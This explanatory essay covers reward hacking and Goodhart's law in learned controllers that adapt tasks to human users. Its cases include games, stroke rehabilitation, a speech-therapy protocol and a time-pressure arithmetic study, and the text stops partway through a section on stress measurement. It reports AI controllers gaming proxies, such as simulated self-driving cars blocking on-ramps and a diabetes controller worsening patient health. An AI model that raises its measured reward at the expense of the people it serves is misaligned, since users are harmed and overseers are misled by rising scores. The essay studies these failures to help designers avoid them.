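# Gaming of Measured Performance by Learned Controllers That Adapt to Human Users

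## How a system adapts to a person's measured performance

Adaptive systems change the tasks they give a person, or how much they help, according to how well the person is doing. A reading program gives a child a harder text after a run of correct answers. A rehabilitation robot supports less of the weight of a patient's arm as the arm gets stronger. The controller is the part of the system that makes these decisions, and for decades designers wrote its decision rule by hand. Many now use an optimisation procedure to find the rule from data, keeping whichever rule produces the best measured performance. A learned controller may suit a person better than any rule a designer would have thought of, but it may also raise measured performance in ways that don't benefit the person.

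Much of the early practice came from video games. *Gun Fight*, an arcade shoot-out from 1975, gave the player who had just lost a round an extra object, such as a cactus, to hide behind. Designers came to call this technique dynamic difficulty adjustment, in which the game changes its own settings during play to keep the player from getting bored or giving up. *AI-Enabled Serious Games* (2026), a review of training games, describes its core as a control loop that measures a performance signal, compares it with a target and adjusts a parameter to shrink the gap. One of the review's examples is the "AI Director" in the zombie game *Left 4 Dead*, which changes the number and difficulty of enemies in response to signs of player stress.

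According to the same review, these game systems aimed at engagement and satisfaction, and had little to do with lasting competence or skill transfer. Those aims are reasonable for entertainment, but training systems have since adopted the same techniques, including the virtual-reality firefighting exercises in *Too Hard, Too Easy, Just Right* (2026). A trainee can enjoy every session and still be unready for a real fire.

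### Once round the loop

*Emotion- and Performance-in-the-Loop* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a dancing game for home exercise that illustrates the stages. The player stands in front of a camera and copies an on-screen dancer. Software locates 33 points on the player's body, compares the pose with the dancer's frame by frame, and awards one of six ratings from "miss" to "perfect". The system also estimates whether the player is in a good or a bad mood, using the camera's images of the face and pulse readings from a wrist sensor. Based on both performance and mood, the controller adjusts the tempo of the song and the thresholds that separate the ratings. (At the starting setting, 90% similarity earns a "perfect".) It makes the game easier for a frustrated player and harder for one who is dancing well and enjoying it. The system then measures the player's response to the new setting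 and repeats the process.

The controller has access to camera images, the player's pulse, and numbers that the software derives from them, but not to the player's fitness or skill. One of the two settings it controls also affects the scoring, since a lower threshold gives the same dancing a better rating. In a 15-minute trial with 20 people, the group with the adaptive game moved with 82.5% accuracy, compared with 74.8% for a group with fixed difficulty. However, a slower song is easier to copy, so a gap like this could come from the tempo as well as from the dancers.

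A learned controller also needs a reward, which is a number that the system computes from measurements of the user. In a dancing game, the reward might be the similarity score, perhaps with a bonus for smiling. The controller's decision rule, which maps what the system has observed to what it does next, is called its policy. Training changes the policy to make the reward as large as possible.

### Three kinds of controller

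The simplest controllers follow a fixed rule, so anyone who reads the rule in advance can work out what it will do. *Protocol for visual-acoustic intervention with service delivery in-person and via telepractice (VISIT)* (McAllister, Preston and colleagues, 2025) describes one used in a trial of speech therapy for children who have trouble pronouncing the English *r*. After an introductory stage, the child practises in blocks of ten attempts, and the clinician presses 1 for a fully correct sound and 0 for anything less. If the child gets 80% or more right, the next block goes up a level. If the child gets 50% or less right, it goes down a level, and in between it stays at the same level. The 17 levels run from single syllables to sentences with several *r* sounds. The child gets less help as the levels rise, with an on-screen display of the child's voice accompanying 80% of attempts at level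 1 and none from level 11 onwards.

A hand-written rule can be more elaborate than this. *A new adaptive videogame for training attention and executive functions* (Montani, De Filippo De Grazia and Zorzi, 2014) describes a maze game that varies the time limit (from 5 to 100 seconds), the difficulty of the task and the pattern of switching between two tasks. The software estimates the player's chance of success at each combination of settings and picks one where it predicts success 75% of the time. In simulated play, the success rate settled at 75% in fewer than 100 trials. The software learns a model of the player, but the designers decided how to use it. They chose a fixed target for the success rate, so the controller does not push success up to 95%. Because weak and strong players both end up near 75%, the success rate carries almost no information about ability, and progress shows instead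 in how hard the settings have become.

An optimiser has no such rule and instead tries settings on the person, searching for those that give the best measurement. Engineers call this human-in-the-loop optimisation. In *Comparing optimized exoskeleton assistance of the hip, knee, and ankle*, four people walked on a treadmill at 1.25 metres per second in a motorised frame that can push on all three joints. Breathing equipment measured how much energy they used, and the system updated the frame's control to reduce it. The experimenters then ran separate validation walks, and their comparisons included walking without the frame. Monteiro, Figueiredo and colleagues (2024), in *Human-in-the-Loop Optimization of Knee Exoskeleton Assistance*, used a search method called CMA-ES, which tests a batch of settings, ranks them by result and draws the next batch from near the best ones. They judged the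 wearer's effort from the twisting force between the leg and the device.

Reinforcement learning searches for a whole policy, which may choose a different setting at every step of a task. At each step the controller observes the person, chooses a setting and receives a reward, and training adjusts the policy to make the expected total as large as possible:

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the reward at the first step, r₂ at the next, and so on, while γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. Because the goal is a high total, a policy can accept a low reward now to get higher ones later. Xu and Zhang (2025) trained such a controller to decide when people doing mental arithmetic should see a display of passing time. Their paper, *Cognitive Exoskeleton*, contrasts it with "myopic" systems, such as a device that vibrates whenever a brain-wave sensor detects a drop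 in engagement. The vibration addresses the momentary drop, but over a whole session it may become another distraction.

Learned adaptation is no longer rare in the clinic. *Machine learning-based adaptive personalization in virtual reality stroke rehabilitation* (Al Tawil, Mohd Hashim and colleagues, 2026) reviews 25 studies in that field alone. Eight used reinforcement learning, and about 80% adjusted the therapy in real time. Patients in the pooled trials gained 7.47 points more than comparison groups on a standard clinical test of arm function. This is encouraging because the test is independent of the games and their scores. But the review accepted comparisons with conventional therapy and even with no treatment, so the figure does not isolate the effect of the learned adaptation.

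### What a search can find

Suppose a walking app sets its user a daily step target, and its developers' goal is to make the user fitter. Fitness is hard to measure, so they use the share of days on which the user reaches the target as a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the goal. The app receives a reward of one point for each such day and learns its own policy for setting targets. A target of 500 steps earns a point nearly every day, but the user gets no fitter. This is gaming, which means raising the proxy in ways that do not serve the goal. Machine-learning papers call it reward hacking. The term "gaming" does not imply intention, since the app has no concept of fitness and learned to set the low target because it scored best.

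Adaptive games relied on loose proxies long before anyone trained a controller on them. *Atari Games Challenge* (2026) distinguishes objective difficulty, the probability that a player fails a task, from subjective difficulty, which only the player can report. Most systems use performance to try to maximise engagement, but very few studies have checked how the two kinds of difficulty relate. In the puzzle game *Fishdom*, the time limit grows after each failure so that any player can pass a level after a few tries, and an observer can therefore learn little about a player from a pass.

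A fixed rule can therefore use a bad measure, but it cannot search for the cases where the measure is bad. In the speech trial, a clinician enters the score by pressing a key, and a lenient clinician's scores would lead the rule to move a child up the levels too soon. The rule has no step that compares lenient clinicians with strict ones and steers children towards the lenient ones. Training a learned controller does include a step of that general kind, because it compares policies by the reward they earn and keeps the one that earns the most, whatever the reason.

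A learned policy that replaced the speech rule might be rewarded for the share of correct attempts. A child might get nine in ten right at level 1, with simple syllables and plenty of help, and six in ten at level 10. The fixed rule moves the child up after every good block, so the share falls as the work gets harder. The learned policy, using the same keypresses, would get the most reward by keeping the child at level 1 throughout treatment. The trial's outcome measure would show the difference, because listeners rate words the child never practised, hearing recordings from before and after treatment in random order.

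The line between fixed-rule and learned controllers is not sharp. Designers who test a dozen versions of a fixed rule and ship the one with the best scores are also searching, only slowly. Users can search too. Players of one game noticed that its difficulty depended on how they had done in the preceding levels, and they began playing badly just before the hard ones. A learned controller differs mainly in the amount of searching, and the more searching there is, the more strongly Goodhart's law applies, the maxim that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

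### Pressure and performance

Designers who adjust time limits often rely on an old idea in psychology that moderate pressure improves performance and strong pressure harms it. If this is right, a graph of performance against pressure looks like an upside-down U, and a controller could find the best level of pressure at its peak.

Textbooks trace the curve to *The Relation of Strength of Stimulus to Rapidity of Habit-Formation* (Yerkes and Dodson, 1908). The experimenters taught forty mice to enter a white box and avoid a black one, gave them an electric shock for each wrong choice, and counted the tests each mouse took to stop making errors. When the boxes differed greatly in brightness, mice learned fastest with the strongest shock (420 units on the experimenters' scale). When the boxes looked much more alike, mice learned fastest with a fairly mild shock of 195 units, although only two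 mice trained at each strength in that condition.

The original result concerned how fast mice learn, and it had a peak in the middle only for the harder discriminations. Diamond, Campbell and colleagues (2007), in *The Temporal Dynamics Model of Emotional Memory Processing*, traced how later accounts omitted these details. In the 1950s Donald Hebb and other psychologists drew a single inverted U without reference to the mice, and from the 1960s later authors attached the names of Yerkes and Dodson to Hebb's curve. Hancock and Ganey (2003), in *From the Inverted-U to the Extended-U*, consider the 1908 study only tangentially related to how people perform under stress. Corbett (2015), in *From law to folklore*, goes further, finding no empirical basis for the law and advising managers not to manipulate their employees' stress in the hope of better work.

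Recent laboratory work has been more favorable to the inverted-U curve. *A disinhibitory circuit mechanism explains a general principle of peak performance* calls the human evidence "mixed at best" and tests the idea on perceptual tasks, using pupil size to measure arousal. Beerendonk, Mejías and colleagues, in *Adaptive arousal regulation*, regard recent pupil studies in people and mice as confirming that performance peaks at moderate arousal. But moment-to-moment changes in arousal are quite different from deadline pressure, and studies of deadlines disagree. Song, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *The nonlinear effect of time pressure on innovation performance*, pooled 50 samples with 15,751 people and found a J-shape, in which high time pressure had the more positive effect. *Mitigating work conditions that can inhibit learning from errors* does report an inverted U between time pressure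 and what employees learn from their mistakes. However, that result came from a post hoc analysis run after the predicted effect failed to appear, and its t-value of 1.51 would ordinarily give a one-sided p-value near 0.07, not the 0.03 printed in the paper.

Moderate arousal probably does help with many quick perceptual judgements. The effect of time pressure on performance seems to depend on the task and on the outcome researchers measure, so designers cannot look up the best level in advance. That is a fair argument for letting a controller learn it. But the controller will learn whatever level is best for the outcomes in its reward, which may not be the best level for the person. Yerkes and Dodson noticed that their mice chose as quickly under strong shocks as under weak ones, but less carefully, so a reward based only on speed would not have reflected the decline.

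### Five routes to an empty gain

A score can rise without real improvement in several ways. The controller can sacrifice something that nobody measures, as with the careless mice. It can also make the task easier or give more help, as with the child who never leaves level 1. When the reward is for improvement, the controller may be able to raise the score by lowering the baseline, the earlier or reference performance against which the system measures improvement. Measurement error can also raise the score, because a search that keeps the highest readings tends to keep those inflated by chance or a faulty sensor. Finally, the controller can change the person's behavior to whatever scores well with that particular system.

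## Why a good measure can fail once it is optimised

Each of these routes starts from a measure that designers had some reason to trust. Economists and social scientists encountered the same problem in the 1970s, when governments began to base policy on statistics that had previously been used only for description.

The British economist Charles Goodhart saw this problem in monetary policy. Central banks wanted to control inflation, which they could not set directly, so in the early 1970s many of them adopted targets for the quantity of money. Money can be counted in several ways, and each country tended to pick the measure that had tracked national income most steadily. By 1975 many of these relationships between money and income had broken down, and the breakdown was worst for the measures the banks had picked. Goodhart told a conference in Sydney that year that any regularity seen in past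 data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". In *Goodhart's law* (2018), he calls this a throwaway line that rested on limited observation. The evidence was mixed, because an oil shock had just hit every economy, and the steadiest of several past relationships is likely to weaken anyway, since part of its steadiness was luck. But Goodhart also gives reasons to expect a collapse. People change their behavior once a target affects them, and the authorities, who want to report success, may overlook manipulated figures.

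Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who worked on evaluating social programs, made a related claim in the same decade. He argued that the more heavily people rely on a number to make social decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the activity it was meant to monitor. One of his examples was a scheme in Texarkana in which outside contractors taught struggling pupils with teaching machines and individualised lessons. The contractors' pay depended on each pupil's gain in test score, and they taught the pupils the answers to questions on the final test. Campbell still thought tests could indicate achievement well under normal teaching, but that they lost this value when the score became the aim of the teaching.

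The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote the version most people know, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", in *'Improving ratings'*, a 1997 article on the spread of audits in British universities. She credited the idea to the accounting scholar Keith Hoskin. Her example was examinations, which become worse at telling students apart the more everyone is expected to do well in them. Her sentence is easier to remember than Goodhart's, but it leaves out his "tend to". Taken literally, it is false, because plenty of targets work tolerably well. It is more useful to ask when a measure will fail and how badly.

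### Paying for one task out of two

Economists had worked out one answer in detail a few years before Strathern wrote. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, consider how large a bonus a school should pay teachers for their pupils' test results. The tests measure basic skills but not curiosity or higher-order thinking, which the school also wants. A teacher has limited energy, so effort on one kind of teaching makes effort on the other more tiring.

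If the tests are accurate, or the teacher doesn't mind risk, the best bonus per unit of measured effort is

bonus = B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ / C₂₂)

Here B₁ is the value to the school of a little more effort on basic skills, and B₂ is the same for thinking skills. C₁₂ is the amount by which effort on basic skills raises the cost of further effort on thinking skills, and C₂₂ is the rate at which that cost rises with effort on thinking skills. The fraction is the unmeasured effort the school loses for each extra unit of measured effort it gains.

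Suppose the fraction is 0.5. If both kinds of teaching are worth 1 per unit, the best bonus is 0.5, half of what the school would pay if the two tasks did not compete. If teaching pupils to think is worth 2, the best bonus is zero, because the school would lose thinking skills worth as much as the basic skills it gained. If teaching them to think is worth more than 2, the formula gives a negative bonus. When work on basic skills makes the other teaching easier, C₁₂ is negative and the school should pay a larger bonus than it otherwise would. Noise in the tests brings the best bonus closer to zero because it exposes the teacher to risk.

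Holmstrom and Milgrom also model a builder renovating a house. The owner can measure whether the job finishes on time but not whether the builder is careful, and a job done without any care is worth nothing. The model assumes that the builder can shift attention freely between speed and care, and is willing to work up to a point without extra pay. On a fixed wage, the builder has no reason to favor either and will divide attention as the owner asks. With any bonus for speed, the builder will put all of it into speed. A fixed wage is therefore the best contract in the model, even if the owner can measure punctuality perfectly.

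Much of this also applies to learned controllers. In a 30-minute therapy session, time spent on the movement that earns reward is taken from other movements. But one of the economists' remedies, making the incentive smaller, does not work for controllers. A small bonus has a mild effect on a teacher because the teacher weighs it against tiredness and a liking for good work. Nothing comparable offsets a controller's reward, so dividing every reward by a thousand does not change the best policy. The closest equivalent to a fixed wage is a hand-written rule that never learns from the score. Holmstrom and Milgrom's other remedy looks more promising. They show that an employer who cannot measure the important work should restrict what else an employee may do on company time, and designers can restrict a controller's options in a similar way.

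### How measure and goal come apart

A measure can lead to neglect of unmeasured work, and it can also mislead about what it was meant to track. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms, which often occur together.

The simplest kind of failure is *regressional*. The measure equals the goal plus random error, so selecting for a high measure selects partly for the goal and partly for lucky error. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay on the theory of artificial agents, gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. In an adaptive system, this failure comes from measurement error. The exoskeleton setting that scores best out of fifty, for example, probably does so partly by luck. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect unavoidable with any inexact measure, but it is often harmless because the chosen setting is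 still likely to be better than average.

How much harm it does to optimise a measure depends on the measure's errors. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, analyse a measure that is the sum of the goal and an error. If the errors follow a bell curve, Goodhart's law holds only weakly. If huge errors are rare but still much more common than huge successes, then among the very highest readings, a higher reading goes with a lower value of the goal. A pulse sensor that occasionally slips and reports nonsense might produce errors of this kind, and a search for the best reading would select them.

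*Extremal* failure happens when optimisation goes beyond the range in which anyone checked the measure. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it was designed for. In rehabilitation, the number of reaches a patient completes may be a fair guide to recovery while the robot carries between 20% and 50% of the arm's weight. At 100%, the robot completes every reach regardless of the patient's condition. *Embedded Agency* points out that such failures are hard to anticipate because a mild search stays among ordinary cases, where the measure still works. A short pilot study could therefore look reassuring only because the controller had not yet searched beyond those cases.

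In the *causal* variant, the measure and the goal are correlated, but raising the measure does not advance the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a study of language models trained on learned rewards, gives answer length as an example. Length may correlate with quality because informative answers are often long, but a model that learns to write longer answers need not write better ones. Similarly, keen pupils may spend more minutes on each page of a reading app, but an app that turns its pages more slowly increases those minutes without making pupils keener. Manheim and Garrabrant also include direct manipulation in this category, as when a teacher alters the grades. An adaptive system has the same fault when the controller can change the baseline or, as in the dancing game, the scoring thresholds.

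The *adversarial* variant requires a second party with its own aims. The standard example is a story, possibly untrue, that the authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the money. The players who lost on purpose to get an easier level did something similar. Whether the controller is itself an adversary depends on whether it counts as a separate party. Manheim and Garrabrant treat a teacher who alters grades as a causal case if the teacher is the one pursuing the goal, and as an adversarial case if the teacher is working for somebody else. A learned controller resembles the second teacher, except that all its aims come from its reward.

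### Can a proxy be impossible to game?

A designer may want a proxy that no policy could exploit. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) defines this property precisely and shows that it is rarely achievable. For a given set of available policies, a proxy and a goal are *hackable* if switching from one policy in the set to another can raise the expected proxy total while lowering the expected goal total. Otherwise the pair is *unhackable*, and a switch that raises the expected proxy total never lowers the expected goal total.

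Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that gives 1 for the attic, 1 for the bedroom and 0 for the kitchen is unhackable, because no choice of rooms scores higher than another on the proxy while being worth less to the owner. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it gives 1 for cleaning the attic alone and 0 for cleaning the other two rooms, which are worth 2 to the owner. If the rooms are instead worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that gives 1 for each is unhackable, even though it scores unequal rooms equally. If the kitchen's value rises to 3, that proxy becomes hackable, because the robot scores more by cleaning the attic and bedroom, worth 2.5 together, than by cleaning the kitchen alone.

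So far, the robot has either cleaned a room or not. If it can also act at random, the previously safe proxy that ignores the kitchen becomes hackable, even though the rewards and the house are the same. A robot that always cleans only the kitchen gives 0 on the proxy and 1 to the owner. A robot that cleans only the attic, and does so half the time, gives 0.5 on both. Switching from the kitchen to the attic therefore raises the proxy but halves the value to the owner.

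Skalse and colleagues prove that this is the general case. A tutor could flip a weighted coin at the start of a course and then follow either the best available policy or the worst for the whole course. By changing the coin's weight, a designer can produce any average result in between. Suppose another policy, P, does as well on the proxy as a coin with a 60% chance of the best policy, but only as well on the goal as a coin with a 40% chance. Switching from a 50% coin to P then raises the proxy and lowers the goal. Such a switch is impossible only if the two percentages match for every possible P, and in that case the proxy ranks all policies exactly as the goal does.

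This argument covers policies that can remember the coin flip. A harder proof extends the result to policies that depend only on the current situation, and to any set of such policies that has "volume". A set has volume if it contains a region in which one can change the probabilities of the actions slightly in every direction. On such a set, a proxy and a goal are unhackable only if they rank all the policies identically or if one of them gives every policy the same total. The result still holds if we consider only policies that score close to the maximum, or only those that act almost without randomness, because both sets have volume.

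The conclusion is different for a finite list of policies, such as five fixed training schedules that a clinic chooses among. If at least two policies on the list behave differently, there is some informative proxy that ranks the policies differently from the goal and is still unhackable. The theorem shows only that such a proxy exists, and the clinic may be using a different one. Reinforcement learning, by contrast, often adjusts the probability of each action continuously, and so works on a set with volume.

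Under this definition, a measure is hackable if a bad switch exists anywhere in the set of policies, even if training may never come near it or the switch leads to a policy that a search for high scores has little reason to visit. The result therefore does not predict that training will go wrong. Skalse and colleagues, who worked with finite environments, acknowledge that their definition is arguably too strict, and write that hackability "is far from a guarantee of hacking".

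### Comparing with a reference policy

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) starts from how designers choose a proxy. Designers picture people behaving as usual and pick a number that rises and falls with what the designers want. A traffic engineer might choose average speed, because on ordinary roads higher speeds go with shorter journeys. Laidlaw and colleagues represent this usual behavior with a reference policy, which they call the base policy.

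A measure counts as a proxy for the goal only if the two are positively correlated over the situations and actions that occur under the reference policy. Without this requirement, a controller trained on the exact opposite of the goal would count as gaming the measure, even though the designer had simply chosen an absurd reward.

Reward hacking has occurred if a policy optimised for the proxy achieves less of the goal than the reference policy did. In a traffic simulator, self-driving cars trained to raise average speed blocked the on-ramps, so traffic on the highway flowed freely while the cars behind the blockage waited indefinitely. In a simulator of patients with type 1 diabetes, the proxy gave too much weight to the cost of insulin, and the score for patients' health fell from −72,600 under the reference policy to −599,000 after training on the proxy. Laidlaw and colleagues found the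 same pattern in all five of their environments, which were all simulations and included one built on a language model. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) adopts this definition of reward hacking and notes that it is less strict than the one from Skalse and colleagues.

An invented example shows how both conditions can hold at once. A tutoring program has two settings, hints on and hints off. The pupil is rested half the time and tired half the time, whichever setting the program uses. The proxy is the number of correct answers out of ten, and the goal is the number of points the practice adds to the pupil's score on a later test without hints.

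| Pupil | Hints | Correct answers (proxy) | Points on later test (goal) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rested | Off | 8 | 4 |
| Tired | Off | 4 | 2 |
| Rested | On | 9 | 1 |
| Tired | On | 9 | 1 |

In this example, the reference policy is a teacher's habit of turning hints on for a random 10% of practice sets. The pupil then averages 6.3 correct answers (the proxy) and gains 2.8 points on the later test (the goal). The covariance is the average product of each row's deviations from the mean proxy and the mean goal, weighted by the row's frequency, and it comes to 1.26. Dividing it by the two standard deviations (2.1 and 1.12) gives a correlation of 0.53, which most people would consider respectable. A controller trained to increase correct answers turns hints on all the time, which raises the proxy from 6.3 to 9 but lowers the gain on the later test from 2.8 points to 1.

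The correlation of 0.53 depends as much on how often the teacher gave hints as on the measure itself. If the teacher never gave hints, the data would contain only the first two rows and the correlation would be a perfect 1, yet the trained controller would do just as much damage. If the teacher gave hints half the time, the correlation would be about −0.2, and anyone who calculated it would have rejected the proxy before training began. The easiest records to find come from policies that seldom or never use the risky setting, and those records make the proxy look most reliable.

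The definition misses one kind of failure in adaptive systems. Suppose that hints did no harm, so that the pupil did equally well on the later test with the controller as with the teacher. The proxy would still have risen from 6.3 to 9 without any benefit, but Laidlaw and colleagues would not call this reward hacking, because the pupil ends up no worse off than under the reference policy. A school that bought the system because of its rising scores would still see no improvement in learning.

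### Why many imperfect measures still work

Every measure is imperfect, yet thermostats, school exams and blood-pressure targets do a good deal of good. The theory allows for this. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) includes a benign grade of failure, in which optimising the measure still maximises the goal. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) also warns against assuming that every proxy turns harmful or that more optimisation always makes things worse. Skalse and colleagues cite an experimental study in which researchers deliberately built flawed proxies for nine settings, and optimising them led to reward hacking in five. That failure rate is lower than Strathern's sentence would suggest, but too high to rely on such proxies with patients.

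The harm depends largely on how hard the controller searches. In several published training runs, the goal and the proxy rose together at first, then the goal suddenly collapsed while the proxy kept rising. A search that stops early, or has few options, may gain the early improvement and avoid the collapse. In the hints example, a cap of 20% on hints would limit the loss to 0.2 points. But because the proxy rises throughout, it can't be used to tell when to stop. Staying close to familiar behavior is not enough either. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) observes that a proxy may already be badly wrong near the starting point, in which case a controller only has to do more of something it already does, such as giving hints in the teacher's case.

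Measuring the likely side effects also helps because, in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, effort shifts away from whatever is not measured. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) recommends using several metrics together with qualitative accounts from people. A tutoring company could track unaided test results and time spent alongside correct answers, and ask pupils what the sessions are like. Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, is more cautious and regards some forms of the problem as unavoidable given the nature of metrics. If the company adds all of its new measures to the reward, they become targets too, and the controller has more measures to trade off against one another.

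The most informative check is whether the proxy tracks the goal under the conditions the optimiser will produce. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* recommends validation under the same selection pressures and interventions that the proxy will guide, which is more demanding than finding a correlation in old records. For the tutor, this would mean trying both settings at random, often enough to compare them, and giving every pupil the later test. That takes weeks and puts some pupils through practice that teaches them little. By contrast, the system records correct answers within seconds and at no extra cost, which is why designers wanted a proxy.

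## Time pressure: faster answers and unmeasured costs

Response time is even easier to record than correct answers, because it takes only a clock. In Xu and Zhang's study of mental arithmetic, the controller observes nothing else about the person, and its reward depends on response time alone.

Every question shows two two-digit numbers and a single digit. The person subtracts the second number from the first and decides whether the single digit divides the result exactly. With 61, 26 and 4, the result is 35 and the right answer is "False". On some questions, a progress bar appears above the problem. It grows by one unit a second, then empties after five seconds and starts again, with no consequence for the person. Xu and Zhang used a bar instead of a clock because they wanted to convey urgency without getting people to count seconds.

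### A reward made of response times

Before each question the controller observes the person's average response time so far and the ten most recent response times. Its only choice is whether to show the bar on that question. After the answer, it receives

step reward = initial response time − current response time

A person who initially takes 6 seconds and now answers in 5 earns the controller 1 point, whether or not the answer is right. The initial response time is a constant that Xu and Zhang took from earlier data, so the controller has no way to inflate it. After the last question, the controller also receives

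end reward = (reduction − 0.1054) / 0.1054

where the reduction is the proportional fall in average response time over the whole session. If response times have not changed, the end reward is −1. A fall of 10.54% gives 0, and a fall of twice that gives 1.

The 10.54% target comes from an earlier experiment with the same task. Xu and Zhang (2023), in *Modelling human logical reasoning process in dynamic environmental stress with cognitive agents*, compared four ways of using the bar with 36 people. Response times fell relative to the first fifth of the session by 1.2% in the group that never saw the bar, 5.4% in the group that always saw it, 3.4% under a hand-written adaptive rule, and 10.5% when the bar appeared at random on half the questions. The only significant difference was between the random and no-bar groups.

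The random group had seven people, and its result was the best of four small groups. Luck probably contributed to that result, which is the regressional failure that Manheim and Garrabrant describe, so the target was probably optimistic. When Xu and Zhang later used random pressure on a larger group, response times fell by only 1.1%, although this time they measured the drop against a separate session without the bar.

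### A simulated student who never makes a hurried mistake

Training the controller took about 50,000 questions, roughly three times as many as the participants in the later trial answered in total. Xu and Zhang therefore trained it on a simulated student they had built from more than 20,000 real answers.

In the simulation, a neural network first learns to solve the sums. A statistical model then uses the network's internal features to predict which answer a person would choose without the bar, and how long they would take. Finally, another learned component processes an image of the bar five times per simulated second and slightly speeds up or slows down the student's progress towards that answer. The bar can therefore change when the student answers, but not which answer they give.

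The controller could therefore put this student under any amount of pressure without causing extra mistakes. A designer who watched accuracy throughout training would have seen no loss, because the simulation could not produce one. Xu and Zhang built it this way because they had told people in the earlier experiment to put accuracy first, and had found no significant difference in accuracy between the four groups. They leave the interaction between speed and accuracy to future work. By contrast, accuracy over the last 20 questions was one of the five inputs to their hand-written rule.

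### The trial with real students

Xu and Zhang recruited 80 students and analysed results from 79, leaving one out because of a technical problem. Each student answered 100 questions in a session without the bar and 100 in a session where it could appear. For half of the students, the trained policy controlled when the bar appeared. For the others, it had a 50% chance of appearing on each question. Half of each group did the session without the bar first.

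Average response time fell by 0.297 seconds (5.3%) with the learned policy and by 0.094 seconds (1.1%) with random pressure. Both differences were statistically significant (P = 0.014 and P = 0.025). The policy reached its 10.54% target with the simulated student but only about half of that with real students, a few of whom did not speed up at all.

The two groups did not differ significantly in how their accuracy changed (P = 0.925). The learned policy also had no significant main effect on anxiety, which students rated on a seven-point scale after each session. However, the difference between the groups in percentage change in anxiety depended on which session came first (P = 0.016), and Xu and Zhang do not explain why.

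These results are reassuring, but they don't rule out harm. Both groups saw the bar on a large share of questions, so any harm it did equally to both would not show up as a difference between them. The analysis also excluded answers that took less than 0.8 seconds, because the student might have pressed a key by accident. That precaution is sensible, but it would also remove the quickest guesses, where a loss of accuracy would probably appear first.

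In interviews, students said they tried to answer before the bar filled, even though they knew there was no penalty, and that this made them faster and more stressed. The policy showed the bar on more than half of the first 20 questions, then much less often, then gradually more often again. Xu and Zhang suggest it had probably learned that pressure makes people more anxious as a session goes on. This seems unlikely, because the simulated student had no anxiety for the policy to learn about, so any pattern it found must have been in response times.

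The study did not show gaming. Students answered faster with no detectable loss of accuracy, as Xu and Zhang wanted. But the controller's reward did little to protect accuracy, because the students' instructions and pay already did so. Xu and Zhang told students to put accuracy first, ranked them by accuracy, and used speed only to break ties. The top three earned $70 and everyone below thirtieth place earned $20. Each wrong answer also cost $1, but pay could not fall below $10, so a student on $20 lost nothing more after ten mistakes.

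The policy also could not learn to exploit students' hurried mistakes, because its training ended before any real student used it. A controller that kept learning from real users, in an app that paid nothing for accuracy, could learn to exploit such mistakes.

### How hurrying trades accuracy for speed

Psychologists often describe quick choices between two answers with the drift-diffusion model, which is also part of Xu and Zhang's simulation. In this model, a person accumulates evidence until the running total reaches either an upper boundary, for the correct answer, or a lower one, for the wrong answer. The total starts midway between them and moves towards the correct answer at an average rate called the drift, while random noise pushes it up and down. Someone in a hurry sets the boundaries closer together than someone who wants to be sure, which makes noise more likely to carry the total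 to the wrong one.

Srivastava, Holmes and Simen (2016), in *Explicit moments of decision times for single- and double-threshold drift-diffusion processes*, give formulas for both effects. With a midway start, they simplify to

error rate = 1 / (1 + e^(2az/σ²))

mean decision time = (z/a) × tanh(az/σ²)

Here a is the drift, z is the distance from the start to either boundary, σ is the size of the noise, and tanh is a function that rises from 0 towards 1. The table sets the noise at 1 and treats the first row as the person's initial performance. The last column is the step reward that Xu and Zhang's formula would give. Reading the question and pressing the button would add the same time to every row, so that time would not affect the reward.

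| How the person answers | Drift | Boundary | Mean decision time | Accuracy | Step reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unhurried | 1 | 1.0 | 0.76 | 88% | 0 |
| With better concentration | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.60 | 95% | 0.16 |
| In a hurry | 1 | 0.6 | 0.32 | 77% | 0.44 |
| By guessing at once | 1 | 0 | 0 | 50% | 0.76 |

Lowering the boundary from 1.0 to 0.6 cuts decision time by more than half and almost doubles the errors, from 12% to 23%. A person who concentrates better, and so takes in evidence 50% faster, becomes both quicker and more accurate. Yet the reward for hurrying is nearly three times the reward for concentrating, and it is highest for someone who answers without looking at the question. Matching the hurried time with the boundary still at 1.0 would require taking in evidence about three times as fast, and a progress bar is unlikely to produce that large an improvement.

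Hurrying is sometimes the better choice, however. *Optimizing sequential decisions in the drift-diffusion model* (2018) treats people and other animals as trying to maximise their rate of correct answers, defined as accuracy divided by the sum of the decision time and the pause before the next question. In the example, a boundary of 0.6 gives a higher rate than a boundary of 1.0 if the pause is shorter than about 2.7. With a longer pause, hurrying saves too small a share of the total time to make up for the extra errors. If each error also cancels out one correct answer, this threshold falls to about 0.7.

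The best boundary therefore depends on the pace of the task and how serious mistakes are. An accuracy of 77% might be reasonable for a student racing through practice sums but not for a nurse checking doses. Xu and Zhang's reward has no term for either factor, so in a task where pressure did lower the boundary, faster answers would earn more reward at any level of accuracy.

### Measuring the stress itself

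One response to this problem is to measure the strain that a speed-based reward ignores. Sahar, Wagner and colleagues (2022), in *Stress-Adaptive Training*, did so by measuring how hard people squeezed a joystick while shooting asteroids in a computer game. They hid the sensors under fabric and did not tell the players about them, so that nobody would change their grip on purpose. The stress reading is

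stress = (current grip − average grip) / standard deviation of grip

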